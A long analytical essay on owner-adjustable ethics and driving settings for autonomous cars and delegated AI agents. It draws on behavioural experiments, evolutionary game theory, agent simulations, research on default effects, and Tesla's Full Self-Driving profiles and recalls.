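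They may also apply less to haggling. De Melo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who negotiated through a program of their own were more demanding than people who negotiated in person, or came closer to the selfish strategy that game theory recommends. Claiming a refund is more like these negotiations than like the air-conditioning game.

### A shared target

Other experimenters have used the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must pay enough into a common pot to avoid a loss. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) gave each of six players 40 units of money, from which they could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. Players kept what they had left if the group contributed at least 120 units, an average of 20 each. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance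 of losing everything.

Eight of the 12 groups whose members played for themselves reached the target, as did 13 of the 15 groups whose members each picked one of five ready-made agents and 7 of the 8 groups whose members each configured their own. Only about 8% of the people who configured an agent made one that never contributed. The most common types of configured agent either gave 2 units every round or gave more when the others were falling behind.

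The samples are small. With agents, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 without them, and a gap this large in favour of agents would turn up about one time in six even if agents made no difference. The game also favours cooperation more than Johanna's crash does. A player who pays a fair share in a successful group keeps 20 units, while a player in a group that pays nothing keeps 4 on average. A selfish player would like the others to pay, but will pay too if the group would otherwise miss the target. In the crash, the selfish setting is better for its owner whatever the others do.

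A larger experiment complicates the result. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) tested 460 people in 115 groups of four and lowered the chance of losing everything after missing the target to 50%. At that level, a player who gives nothing in a group that fails does as well on average as one who pays a fair share in a group that succeeds. In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played directly reached their target, but only 42 of the 71 that used programmed agents did.

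Selfishness doesn't explain the difference. The agents contributed in more rounds than people did. When the only choices were 0, 2 and 4, groups with agents also gave more in total, an average of 92 against a target of 80. When players could also give 1 or 3, the totals didn't differ significantly. Groups with agents failed more often because their totals varied so widely, with some far above the target and others just short of it. A person who plays directly can see in round eight that the pot needs six more units, but someone who wrote the strategy before round one can't adjust it. Owners who set a machine in advance may therefore coordinate badly even if they are all generous.

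### Whether a first choice would last

Gogoll and Müller expect scrupulous owners to switch to selfish settings only later, so a single generous choice cannot refute them. An experiment that tests their prediction has to let people see what happened and then choose again.

Two of these experiments let people revise their programs. De Melo and colleagues let participants in one version of the air-conditioning game change their program at any time, and the programmers still cooperated more than people who played directly. Terrucha and colleagues gave their groups an unannounced second game and let everyone reprogram their agent for it. Members of groups that had failed the first game raised their contributions by much more than members of groups that had succeeded. But among groups that played directly, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded.

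This is the opposite of the expected unravelling, and it happened even though contributions were more unequal within the groups that used agents. Terrucha and colleagues wonder whether people who act through agents read a low contribution as a programming mistake rather than as greed, or whether they plan more calmly. If the first explanation is right, their patience might not last as they gain experience, because an owner who learned from sales figures that, say, 40% of cars have the selfish setting could not blame that on programming mistakes.

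Two games in one sitting also cover only a short time. Mell, Lucas and Gratch studied people who instruct an agent to negotiate for them, and found that experience with an artificial agent could change which tactics they endorsed, often dramatically. The instructions people give on the first day may therefore be a poor predictor of the ones they use a year later. An agent may also not follow its instructions closely. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models set priorities, and the models' choices in games matched those priorities only broadly.

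The experiments also differ from a market in who takes part. The researchers assigned people to use agents, while real owners choose whether to buy one. When Fernández Domingos and colleagues asked participants whether they would use an agent again, most said they would rather play themselves, although those who had configured their own agent were more willing to use one again. Buyers may be people who like to delegate, or people who expect an agent to get them a better deal, and the second group could be more selfish than the average participant. The experimenters also required everyone to choose a setting, while many owners will keep the default.

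### What others think an agent may do

Owners may hold back from a selfish setting because other people would disapprove. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured how people judge a language model that divides money for someone. They showed a representative UK sample of 1,153 people all eleven ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds between one person and a stranger who has no say. Half read that the person decided, and half that the person had left the decision to a language model. Participants rated how socially appropriate each split was, and could earn an extra 50p by matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what they thought most people believed instead of their private opinion.

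Both halves rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But eight of the eleven splits got lower ratings when they came from a language model, and the difference was larger for splits that favoured the owner. It was greatest when the stranger received £4, at about 0.21 on a four-answer scale from −1 to 1, or about a third of the distance between neighbouring answers. The rating for the equal split fell by nearly as much. An equal split isn't greedy, so much of the disapproval must have been for leaving the decision to a machine.

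In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged decisions in the ultimatum game. They thought it about as appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to do so. They were more tolerant of people rejecting an offer from a language model than the same offer from a human, most clearly when the offer was a generous £6 or more. Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so greed again can't explain the difference.

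Nobody in these two experiments chose a setting, so the experiments show the standards an owner would be judged by, not what the owner would do. Niszczota and Antoniou note that such judgements of appropriateness do predict how people behave in similar games. But an owner who asked for a mean offer could escape disapproval by blaming the model, because a stranger who receives £2 out of £10 can't tell whether the owner asked for it or the model came up with it.

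## When others can see the setting

In Johanna's crash, the selfish setting was to her advantage because no other car could tell what she had chosen. If agents knew each other's settings before they acted, an owner who changed her own setting would also change how other people's agents treated her. Depending on the kind of conflict, this can lead owners to choose more generous settings or to replace selfish settings with spiteful ones.

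### Two agents and a single number

Two owners each have an agent that decides how much effort to put into some activity. If the first agent's effort is a and the second's is b, the first owner's payoff is

a(1 + k·b − a)

and the second owner's is b(1 + k·a − b). Each agent's effort brings in something, but extra effort becomes more and more costly. The number k measures how much one agent's effort changes the value of the other's. It is positive when the efforts help each other, as when two assistants prepare halves of a joint grant application, and negative when they get in each other's way, as when two boats fish the same lake.

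Each agent maximises its owner's payoff plus an altruism weight, w, times the other owner's payoff. A small increase in a changes this sum at the rate 1 + k·b − 2a + w·k·b, so the first agent raises its effort until that rate is zero, which happens when

a = (1 + k(1 + w)b)/2.

If the weights are hidden, the second agent cannot respond to w, so the first owner has to take b as given. Her payoff is then highest at a = (1 + k·b)/2, which is what an agent with a weight of 0 chooses. Any other weight lowers her payoff, so both owners choose 0. With k = 0.5, each agent's effort is two-thirds and each owner gets 0.444. Two impartial agents would each make an effort of 1 and give each owner 0.5. But if one owner secretly switched her impartial agent to selfish, she would get 0.563 and the other would get 0.375. The fishing families face the same problem.

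If the weights are visible, the second agent takes the first one's into account. Suppose the second agent's weight is v. By the same rule it chooses b = (1 + k(1 + v)a)/2, so every extra unit of a changes b by k(1 + v)/2. Call this response r. Each unit of b is worth k·a to the first owner, so her payoff now changes at the rate 1 + k·b − 2a + k·a·r when her agent does slightly more. Her agent's own calculation has w·k·b in place of k·a·r. The agent therefore does what is best for her if w·b = r·a. Since the two owners are in the same position, they end up with equal weights and equal efforts, which leaves w = r, or

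w = k(1 + w)/2, and so w = k/(2 − k).

An owner's best weight equals the change in the other agent's effort when her own agent does one unit more. For k = 0.5 it is one-third. Each owner then gets 0.469, which recovers a little under half of what they lose when both are selfish. The table gives one owner's payoff for three possible weights on each side.

| Own weight | Other's weight 0 | Other's weight 1/3 | Other's weight 1 |
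|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.510 |
| 1/3 | 0.446 | 0.469 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.450 | 0.500 |

Of the three settings, one-third is the best choice in every column. A visibly generous agent does more, which makes it worthwhile for the other agent to do more too, and the generous owner shares in the gain. Going first brings little reward, since an owner who moves from 0 to one-third while her neighbour stays selfish gains only 0.002, and the neighbour gains ten times as much. Visibility also doesn't take the owners all the way to 0.5, because someone facing an impartial agent still does better with a weight below 1.

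### When visibility makes things worse

With k = −0.5, as with a shared resource, the same formula gives a weight of −0.2. An agent with a negative weight will accept a small loss if its neighbour loses more. It visibly takes more from the lake, so the other agent finds fishing less worthwhile and cuts back, which benefits the first agent's owner. But both owners reason this way, so both agents overfish and each owner gets 0.156, compared with 0.160 if both agents were merely selfish and 0.167 if both were impartial. In this case, the owners would do better if nobody could see the settings.

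Economists worked this out while studying how evolution might shape people's motives. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed modeling preferences as what evolves. People act rationally on whatever preferences they have, and the preferences that bring the best material results spread. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, applied this approach and found that altruism's stability depends on whether the interaction is one of strategic complements, where more effort by one side makes more effort worthwhile for the other, or strategic substitutes, where more effort by one side makes less effort worthwhile for the other. The payoff formula above is a version of theirs. They at first allowed only selfish and altruistic preferences, and later writers pointed out that with substitutes the stable preference is spite. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of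 Spiteful Preferences*, also showed that when preferences are hidden, only selfish ones are stable.

Alger and Weibull's survey of this literature, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018), illustrates the difference with food. Hunting big game takes teamwork, so one hunter's effort makes another's more useful. Gathering scarce roots and berries is closer to fishing on the shared lake. The theory predicts more altruism among people who lived mainly by hunting.

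Alger and Weibull also describe a business version, which Fershtman and Judd published in 1987. It resembles choosing an ethics setting because an owner deliberately gives someone else a goal different from her own. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of £10 minus their combined output, and each unit costs £4 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm sells 2 units and earns £4. An owner can do better by visibly paying her manager partly for sales revenue, because her manager then produces more and the rival cuts back. When both owners do this, in equilibrium they give their managers a goal weighted 70% on profit and 30% on sales revenue. Each firm then sells 2.4 units and earns only £2.88. Both owners lose from this visible aggression, while customers gain because the price falls from £6 to £5.20.

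On the road, visibility could reward aggressive settings. Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one. If one pushes on and the other gives way, the first gets 4 and the second gets 0. If both give way, each gets 2, and if both push on, each gets −1. Two selfish cars that haven't committed to either move will each push on two-thirds of the time, for an average payoff of two-thirds. An owner whose car visibly never gives way does much better, because a selfish car that recognises it will let it through. Other owners copy her until, according to Alger and Weibull, 10 out of every 13 cars never give way and the other 3 adapt to the car they meet. Everyone then averages 2/13, less than a quarter of what they got when settings were hidden. This assumes that an owner can choose only to push always, to yield always or to adapt selfishly.

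### A setting that depends on the other car's

The outcome improves if owners can choose from a wider range of preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found in *Evolution of Preferences* that when people can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no common way of behaving would give everybody more. When they can't, a stable outcome must be an ordinary selfish equilibrium. The dial with one number failed to reach 0.5 because an altruism weight treats everyone alike. With a preference that discriminates, owners can be generous to those who share it and guarded with the rest.

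If cars can see each other's settings, one option might be "impartial towards cars that are impartial, selfish towards the rest". When two cars with this setting meet, the rule is circular, because each has to be impartial only if the other is. To avoid this, the definition of "impartial" has to include any car with the same conditional rule.

Suppose the three riders whom the lone car can spare in Johanna's crash now share one car, which uses Johanna's setting whenever she is among them. Her yearly chance of being the lone rider is still p, and her chance of being one of the three is 3p.

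| Johanna's setting | Everyone else conditional | Everyone else selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | p | 3p |
| Selfish | 3p | 3p |

If everyone has the conditional setting, Johanna dies only when she is the lone rider. If she alone switches to the selfish setting, she is safe when riding alone, but the lone rider's car no longer spares her when she is one of the three, and her risk triples. Nobody gains by switching, so universal adoption is an equilibrium. Universal selfishness is also an equilibrium, but the first owner to switch from it to the conditional setting loses nothing, whereas an unconditionally impartial owner among selfish ones has a risk of 4p. Once a tenth of the others have adopted the conditional setting, an owner who adopts it has a risk of 2.8p, compared with 3p for a selfish owner, and the advantage grows with every further adopter. Alger and Weibull describe a similar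 way out of mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the "secret handshake", in which newcomers recognise and cooperate with each other while treating everybody else as before.

The result depends on the three riders sharing a car. If they were in three separate cars and only Johanna's was selfish, the lone rider's car would still swerve to save the two impartial owners, because two lives outweigh one. That would save Johanna as well, so she would face no risk as a defector. To punish her, the lone rider's car would have to kill two people who had kept to the rule. Even when the three share a car, the punishment also falls on whoever is travelling with her, including her children.

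The arrangement can also break down if too many owners choose unconditional impartiality. When every car is impartial or conditional, the two settings behave identically, so owners have no reason to prefer the conditional one and might switch to the simpler impartial one. A selfish car would then meet more cars that spare it whatever its setting. With the payoffs in the table, selfishness becomes advantageous again once more than two-thirds of owners are unconditionally impartial, because too few conditional cars remain to deter it.

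None of this protects pedestrians. They have no setting of their own, so they belong to "the rest", and a lone rider's car would kill three of them to save its passenger. Owners could widen the rule so that a car gets impartial treatment only if it also treats pedestrians impartially. Suppose Johanna's yearly chance of being a lone rider facing three pedestrians is u. Her risk is p + u if she keeps the wider rule and 3p if she breaks it, so she keeps it as long as u is less than 2p. Someone who drives alone through a busy town every day might well be safer breaking it. The other owners would also have to refuse to spare a car because of how it treats pedestrians, although they gain nothing from that condition as owners.

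### Farms, beer and humans

In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), Princeton economist Sylvain Chassang studied whether a population of agents can enforce a rule like this on itself. He simulated an economy of 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, each run by an AI agent. In every round, the agents choose seeds, and then each barley farm meets a random hops farm. If both agree to trade, they brew beer. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in growth.

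Like the pedestrians, the humans receive something but have nothing to trade in return. Each round, 40 farms close and other farms take over their places. The farms that invested most have the best chance of taking one over. The new farm inherits the winner's constitution, a short list of principles in plain English that a language model reads before every decision. The agents also revise their constitutions after each round in response to how they did, and there is a one-in-four chance that one principle is replaced by a new one based only on the farm's latest experience. Partners can read each other's constitutions before agreeing to trade.

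Chassang ran ten simulations for each type, each starting with 100 identical constitutions and lasting 100 rounds. The simplest type, the altruist, returned at least half of its beer to humans and traded with anyone. The enforcer also refused to trade with farms that did not commit to returning at least 40%. The norm enforcer also required its partners to be selective about their own partners, "including a rule like this one".

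Simple altruism declined quickly. A farm that keeps all its beer invests twice as much as one that gives away half, so it wins new farms at twice the rate. With 40% of farms changing hands every round, one selfish farm among altruists would grow to about five within five rounds, even if no altruist revised its principles.

Enforcement slowed this down. In Chassang's theoretical model, the plain enforcer's rule is still vulnerable because nobody penalises a farm for dropping its trading restriction. Farms can lose the restriction without being worse off, and then nothing enforces the sharing rule. The norm enforcer's rule prevents this because it also excludes farms that stop enforcing. In theory, a population of norm enforcers can drive out any rare newcomer. Unconditionally impartial owners could undermine the conditional car setting in the same way that farms without the restriction undermine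 the plain enforcer's rule.

In the simulation, the norm enforcers held out longer than the others and then collapsed more steeply. A selfish farm keeps all its beer but can trade only with other selfish farms, so its growth is proportional to s, the fraction of farms that are selfish. The rest are enforcers, who give away half their beer and trade only with each other, so their growth is proportional to (1 − s)/2. The two rates are equal when s is one-third. Below that the selfish farms die out, and above it the enforcers do, because they trade with too few farms to make up for the beer they give away. Repeated mutations eventually push s above one-third in a finite population, and returning is harder because selfish farms then need to fall from nearly all of the population to a third. With only ten farms and rare mutations, the population consists of enforcers about 0.2% of the time in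 the long run, according to Chassang's formula.

This led him to a pragmatic norm enforcer, which shares and enforces only when its own kind is in a large enough majority and otherwise behaves like a selfish farm. In the theoretical model with two types, a population that includes this rule spends at least half its time in the long run with every farm following it. He simulated a milder version, which returned half its beer when its partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. It dropped most of its trading restrictions when the average farm had returned less than 40% in the previous round.

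| Starting constitution | Beer brewed | Beer sent to humans | Share sent to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Enforcer | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

The norm enforcers sent a larger share to humans than the plain enforcers did, but hardly more beer, because they refused so many trades. The pragmatic farms sent about a quarter more beer than either, though with ten runs each the difference is only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). The pragmatic rule also did not stop the decline in sharing, although farms using it shared more than both other enforcers throughout. For the first three types, the share had fallen to about 6% in the last 20 rounds.

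These figures are not a forecast for any real market, because Chassang set the rates of replacement and mutation high to reduce computation, and the agents revised their principles with productivity in mind. The comparison between the types is more informative. It suggests that an owner who refuses to be exploited can help preserve a norm, provided that she returns to it when enough others have. Scrupulous car owners who switch to the selfish setting only speed up the collapse, whereas switching keeps Chassang's pragmatic farms in business until sharing is viable again.

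The farming game also gives less reason to cooperate than Johanna's crash does. Beer sent to humans never comes back, so a population in which everyone shares grows no faster than one in which nobody does. Owners who all keep the conditional setting cut their own risk from 3p to p, so they have a reason to keep it. The farms are therefore a fair comparison for rules that protect pedestrians, but too pessimistic for rules that protect other owners. Chassang adds that agents can discipline each other only while production stays decentralised, since a firm that needs no partners loses nothing by being excluded.

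### Loyal agents and honest owners

Making each agent perfectly loyal to its owner would not solve these problems. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish failures of control, where an agent does not do what its owner wants, from failures of cooperation, where agents work badly together. They prove that even if every agent shares its owner's exact preferences and pursues them flawlessly, a game's only equilibrium can leave the owners arbitrarily worse off than they could have been.

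In their example, two cars choose between a motorway and a scenic coast road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car's passengers and the coast road 2, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers the motorway's value by 3 or the coast road's by 2. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If one took the coast road instead, it would get 2 and the other would get 6, for a total of 8 rather than 6. By taking turns, they could average 4 each.

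Two impartial cars could find that split, but they could also each make way for the other, both end up on the coast road and get nothing. A high altruism weight doesn't determine which car should give way. Sourbut and colleagues therefore treat agents' ability to coordinate as separate from the similarity of their goals, and argue that good outcomes in general need both, as well as agents that are individually loyal and competent.

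An owner may also have reason to mislead her own agent. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) asked when people do best by describing themselves truthfully to a proxy, such as an automated bidder or a language model. He proved that the most an owner can gain by misdescribing herself is the difference, in value to her, between what the proxy does with an honest description and the best she could get it to do with another one. Honesty is therefore her best policy only if the proxy, given an honest description, already does the best thing for her that it can be steered to do. In one of his examples, a bidder's best bid is half of what the item is worth to her, but a cautious rule limits her agent to 40% of the value she reports. If she overstates the value by a quarter, she gets the bid she wanted.

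Dube concludes that a restriction on an agent cannot do three things at once: change what the agent would do for an honest owner, keep honesty the owner's best policy, and still allow her best outcome. He tested language models from five providers under a cap of this kind, and with every model an honest owner missed gains that an exaggerating owner could have had.

The same trick would work on a visible ethics setting. In the example with k = 0.5, where both owners have set their agents to one-third, one owner could leave her weight on display but privately tell her agent that its effort earns her 0.875 per unit instead of 1. The agent would then make an effort of 0.6875 instead of 0.75, the same effort a secretly selfish agent would have made, and her payoff would rise from 0.469 to 0.473. The other agent can read the weight but not the owner's instructions, so the display no longer reveals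 how her agent will behave, and once other owners realise this, a displayed weight is no more useful than a hidden one.

### Proving a setting

An owner who chooses the selfish setting would want her car to signal that it is impartial. A conditional setting therefore needs proof of other cars' settings that is hard to forge, and a rule for how to treat cars that offer no proof.

Suppose that conditional cars act impartially unless they detect that the other car is selfish, and that they can do so in a fraction d of encounters. A selfish owner's risk is then 3p × d, because she dies only when she is one of the three and the lone rider's car has detected her setting. That exceeds the honest owner's risk of p only if d is more than one-third. Under a stricter rule, cars would be impartial only after seeing proof that the other car is honest. Selfishness would then never lower an owner's risk,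 assuming that nobody could fake the proof, but honest cars would sometimes fail to recognise each other. If proof worked in only a tenth of encounters, every owner's risk would be 2.8p, almost as high as if all cars were selfish.

Dekel and colleagues found that an outcome that is stable when people know nothing of each other's preferences can become unstable if they sometimes see those preferences perfectly, even very rarely. Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that such outcomes remain stable if people receive only an almost uninformative signal, however often they receive it. For cars, rare but reliable inspections of other cars' software could do more to dislodge selfish settings than a badge that every car displays and anyone can copy.

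It is hard to say what a reliable inspection would examine. An inspector could read the number set on a car with the 2017 version of the ethical knob, but there is no such number in a car whose neural network has learned its own behaviour or in an assistant that follows written principles. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its Claude models, but that it may be hard to check that the model applies it at every key decision, or to verify all its choices without exposing the company's internal information and trade secrets. A disclosure rule would have the same problem, since it could make owners or makers state a setting without giving others a way to check it.

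Chassang suggests that agents might instead respond to what other agents have been seen to do. This suits assistants that haggle or share calendars every day, because their records build up quickly and a selfish owner cannot hide her setting for long unless she can start again under a new name. It also suits route choices, if cars keep track of who takes the slower road. But a crash setting may never be used in a car's lifetime, so its owner may have no record, and a record created by a crash comes too late to protect the people in the other car.

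## Defaults, competition between makers, and the driving profiles already on sale

In Gogoll and Müller's argument, owners make all the choices. In practice the maker decides which settings a car offers and which one is the default, so a "race to selfish defaults" could mean that owners choose more selfish settings, that makers ship a selfish default to win buyers, or that makers keep adding more selfish options, whatever the default is. Any of these could happen without the others. Most owners might switch away from an impartial default, a selfish default might stay in place because nobody opens the menu, and a maker could add an extreme option that hardly anyone uses. The surveys and experiments on what owners would choose bear only on the first possibility.

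### How strongly a default holds

Many people keep whatever setting they are given. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each study compared a group that got an option unless they refused it with a group that got it only if they asked. On average, preselecting the option raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Where the choice was a plain yes or no, the difference was about 27 percentage points.

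Of the 58 studies, 46 had clearly positive results, ten showed no clear effect and two had the opposite result. Defaults worked better in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and better when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. An owner who has never thought about crash settings would probably take the factory setting as the maker's advice. But the studies covered choices such as vaccination and electricity pricing, and people might consider the options more carefully when choosing who dies.

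The average may also be too high. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a larger collection of studies on "nudges", which are changes to how a choice is presented. They concluded that journals had published successful studies far more readily than failures. After they corrected for this, the average effect of changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, fell from 0.58 to between 0.12 and 0.23, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether there was any average effect. Defaults may do better than the rest of that category. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts their effect at 0.58, but from only 14 results and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

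The disagreement matters for Johanna's crash, where free choice leaves every owner worse off once more than a third are selfish. Suppose a quarter of owners would pick the selfish setting if their cars arrived with the impartial one. If makers ship the selfish setting instead and that raises its share by 27 points, 52% of owners have it, and even a selfish owner's yearly risk is 1.56p, compared with p under a common rule. Maier and colleagues' corrected effects would raise the share only to between 30% and 36%, a range that includes the one-third threshold.

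Owners would tend to keep an impartial default just as they would a selfish one, so it would protect pedestrians from those who are only mildly tempted to choose a selfish setting.

### Why a maker might ship a selfish default

Contissa and colleagues expect competition to push carmakers towards protecting passengers, because passengers are the customers. Their reasoning is about cars with one fixed setting, but it also applies to a default.

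Suppose two makers sell similar cars and split 100 buyers evenly. If only one maker sets its cars to protect passengers by default, twenty of the buyers will choose that maker. Each car earns a profit of 1, but lawsuits and bad publicity reduce this to 0.9 for cars with the protective default.

| A maker's default | Profit if the rival's default is impartial | Profit if the rival's default is protective |
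|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 50 | 40 |
| Protective | 54 | 45 |

Each maker earns more by shipping the protective default, whatever its rival does, so both ship it and earn 45 each instead of 50. The makers face the same prisoner's dilemma as the owners. An industry standard could restore the 50, but each maker would earn 4 more by breaking it, which adds to Gogoll and Müller's doubts about such standards.

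The example depends heavily on the publicity cost. If that cost exceeded a fifth of the profit on each car, a maker would do better with the impartial default in both columns, and no standard would be needed.

The argument that the market rewards selfishness also depends on buyers noticing the default, but defaults are strong largely when people give them little attention. Makers have no reason to choose a selfish default for buyers who never look at the setting, and buyers who do look can change it. Defaults could both affect sales and keep their influence only if buyers heard about them before buying, perhaps from a headline about a car that would sacrifice its driver, and then forgot about them. That is plausible, but it is a narrower claim than saying that the market rewards selfishness in general.

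### The Mercedes quotation

In October 2016, *Fortune* reported that Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager for driver assistance and safety, had said the company's future autonomous cars would put their occupants first, even if pedestrians died (Morris, 2016). He made the remark "Save the one in the car" to *Car and Driver* at the Paris Motor Show.

Daimler, the parent company, retreated within about a week. In a statement reproduced in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, the company said that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo and that it had never decided in favour of occupants. It also said that neither programmers nor machines are entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that choosing one person over another is illegal in Germany. Daimler promised to follow the law and whatever society finds acceptable.

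The episode is weak evidence that makers will favour their customers, though people often cite it as proof. Von Hugo was talking about cars that did not exist, and his employer disowned the remark. He also reportedly spoke of saving the one person the car can be sure of saving, which is a reason based on the probabilities in the knob's formula rather than a selfish weight on the passenger's life. If swerving would certainly kill the passenger and going straight would have a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian, an impartial car would go straight too. With three pedestrians each at that risk, going straight would cause 2.1 expected deaths against one, so only a preference for the occupant could justify it.

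The episode does show that bad publicity is a real risk. The writer at Jalopnik thought Mercedes could only avoid the question, because protecting rich owners sounded monstrous and protecting pedestrians would put off buyers. A company in that position has a reason to keep its default secret, which means the default can't attract customers.

### Why a maker might lengthen the dial

A maker can defend a selfish option more easily than a selfish default. Nobody has to use the option, so it can attract a few enthusiasts without alienating other buyers. It also shifts some responsibility from the maker to the passenger. Contissa and colleagues expect that an ethical knob would leave the maker with roughly the liabilities it has for ordinary cars, which could help it bring self-driving cars to market. If the knob permits illegal behaviour, however, they would hold the maker liable along with the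 passenger.

A new extreme setting may also make the old one look moderate, and a rival's customers may ask for it too. Makers would then be racing to offer more extreme settings, even if the default never changed.

The driving profiles in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software are the closest thing to an adjustable ethics setting in cars on the road. FSD steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. The profiles control speed and lane changes, which create smaller risks on every trip, rather than whom to save in a crash.

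### A setting for rolling through stop signs

Tesla had tested an option called "Mad Max" for lane changes by 2018. In October 2020, it sent early users of FSD's test version a function called "rolling stop", which let the car drive through a crossing with stop signs on every road at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the owner had to have enabled the function in the profile settings, and every road into the crossing needed a limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to be approaching at below 5.6 mph with good visibility, and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

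Owners who turned on rolling stops saved very little time. A car that slows from 5.6 mph to a halt and speeds up again at a gentle 2 metres per second squared loses about 1.25 seconds compared with one that rolls through. At ten stop signs a day, that adds up to roughly 76 minutes a year, plus any time spent standing still.

The conditions kept the risk low, but they all depended on what the car had detected. A full stop gives the car's sensors and the driver a second look, which matters most to a cyclist they missed. That cyclist bears most of the danger from the setting without getting any of the 76 minutes.

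Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars. A software update switched off the function, an owner-selected setting that broke the law, in every car at once, including those of owners who liked it. Tesla knew of no crash caused by the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

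A year after removing the option, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD. According to Fortune (2023), the reasons included incomplete stops and not always following speed limits.

### From Sloth to Mad Max

Teslarati's *Tesla FSD update makes speed profiles available on more roads* reports that a later update extended the profiles, which had worked only on highways, to any road with a speed limit of 50 or more. In October 2025, with version 14 of FSD, Tesla added slower and faster profiles, and the list is now Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Tesla's release notes, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at FSD Mad Max mode’s killer feature*, describe Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than Hurry".

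The regulator had already opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas on 9 October 2025, over FSD running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes. It had 58 reports of such incidents, involving 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to the Xinhua report in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Later that month the regulator said it had contacted Tesla about Mad Max, and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic laws.

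That position leaves the owner answerable for a speed she sets only indirectly. Earlier versions let her choose a maximum speed, but version 14 removed that control. She now picks a named profile, and the software determines how fast the car goes. An update can change the speeds a profile allows. In November 2025, a tester for Teslarati found that Hurry seemed to go no more than 10 mph over the limit on highways, and that the gap between Hurry and Mad Max had become so wide that switching down made the car brake abruptly.

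In August 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, refused to bring back the maximum speed setting. Teslarati reports that he called it "an anti pattern", an engineer's term for a common design that does more harm than good, and said Tesla was working on learning "user's implied preferences" instead. *车主诉求被拒！特斯拉砍掉FSD最高速度设置* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports that some owners complained that Standard drives too fast, while others found that Mad Max sometimes stays below the speed limit. One told Elluswamy that Tesla should then take responsibility for speeding tickets, which owners still pay.

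A column in Electrek (2026) makes the same complaint. Its writer accepts responsibility for the car but argues that a driver who answers for the speed needs a tool to set it, and plans to use FSD only on highways until Tesla restores one. Lin feared that giving owners a choice of settings would also shift responsibility onto them, but these owners are still responsible even though they now have less choice. When Colorado police stopped a man for speeding, he tried to refuse responsibility altogether, telling them, "I wasn't driving." The police released the video as a warning to other motorists (TechRadar, *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'*).

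A car that learned its owner's implied preferences would go further. If it adapts to what the owner seems to want, an owner who often presses the accelerator may end up with a selfish car without ever opening a menu. The car gets no such signals from people outside it, unless the software counts the times the owner brakes for them.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

A faster profile saves the owner time, but each further increase in speed saves less. The table shows this for a 20-mile highway trip with a 65 mph limit. The middle row matches the tester's impression of Hurry, and the last row is an invented figure for a more aggressive car.

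| Speed | Trip time | Time saved by the last 10 mph | Energy of the car compared with 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 mph | 18.5 minutes | – | 1.00 |
| 75 mph | 16.0 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1.33 |
| 85 mph | 14.1 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 1.71 |

The energy absorbed in a crash rises with the square of the speed, and some of it reaches the owner. An owner who picks Mad Max therefore accepts more danger to other people and herself for the sake of convenience. The ethical knob's egoistic mode, by contrast, would let somebody else die to spare the passenger the smallest risk, so it would never speed to save her two minutes.

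Her gain from frequent lane changes is different because it comes at other drivers' expense. On a crowded road where cars follow two seconds apart, a car that weaves past ten others arrives 20 seconds sooner, and each of the ten arrives two seconds later, so the total travel time is unchanged. If every car did this, nobody would gain any time, but the extra lane changes would still add risk, which is the kind of dilemma Gogoll and Müller described.

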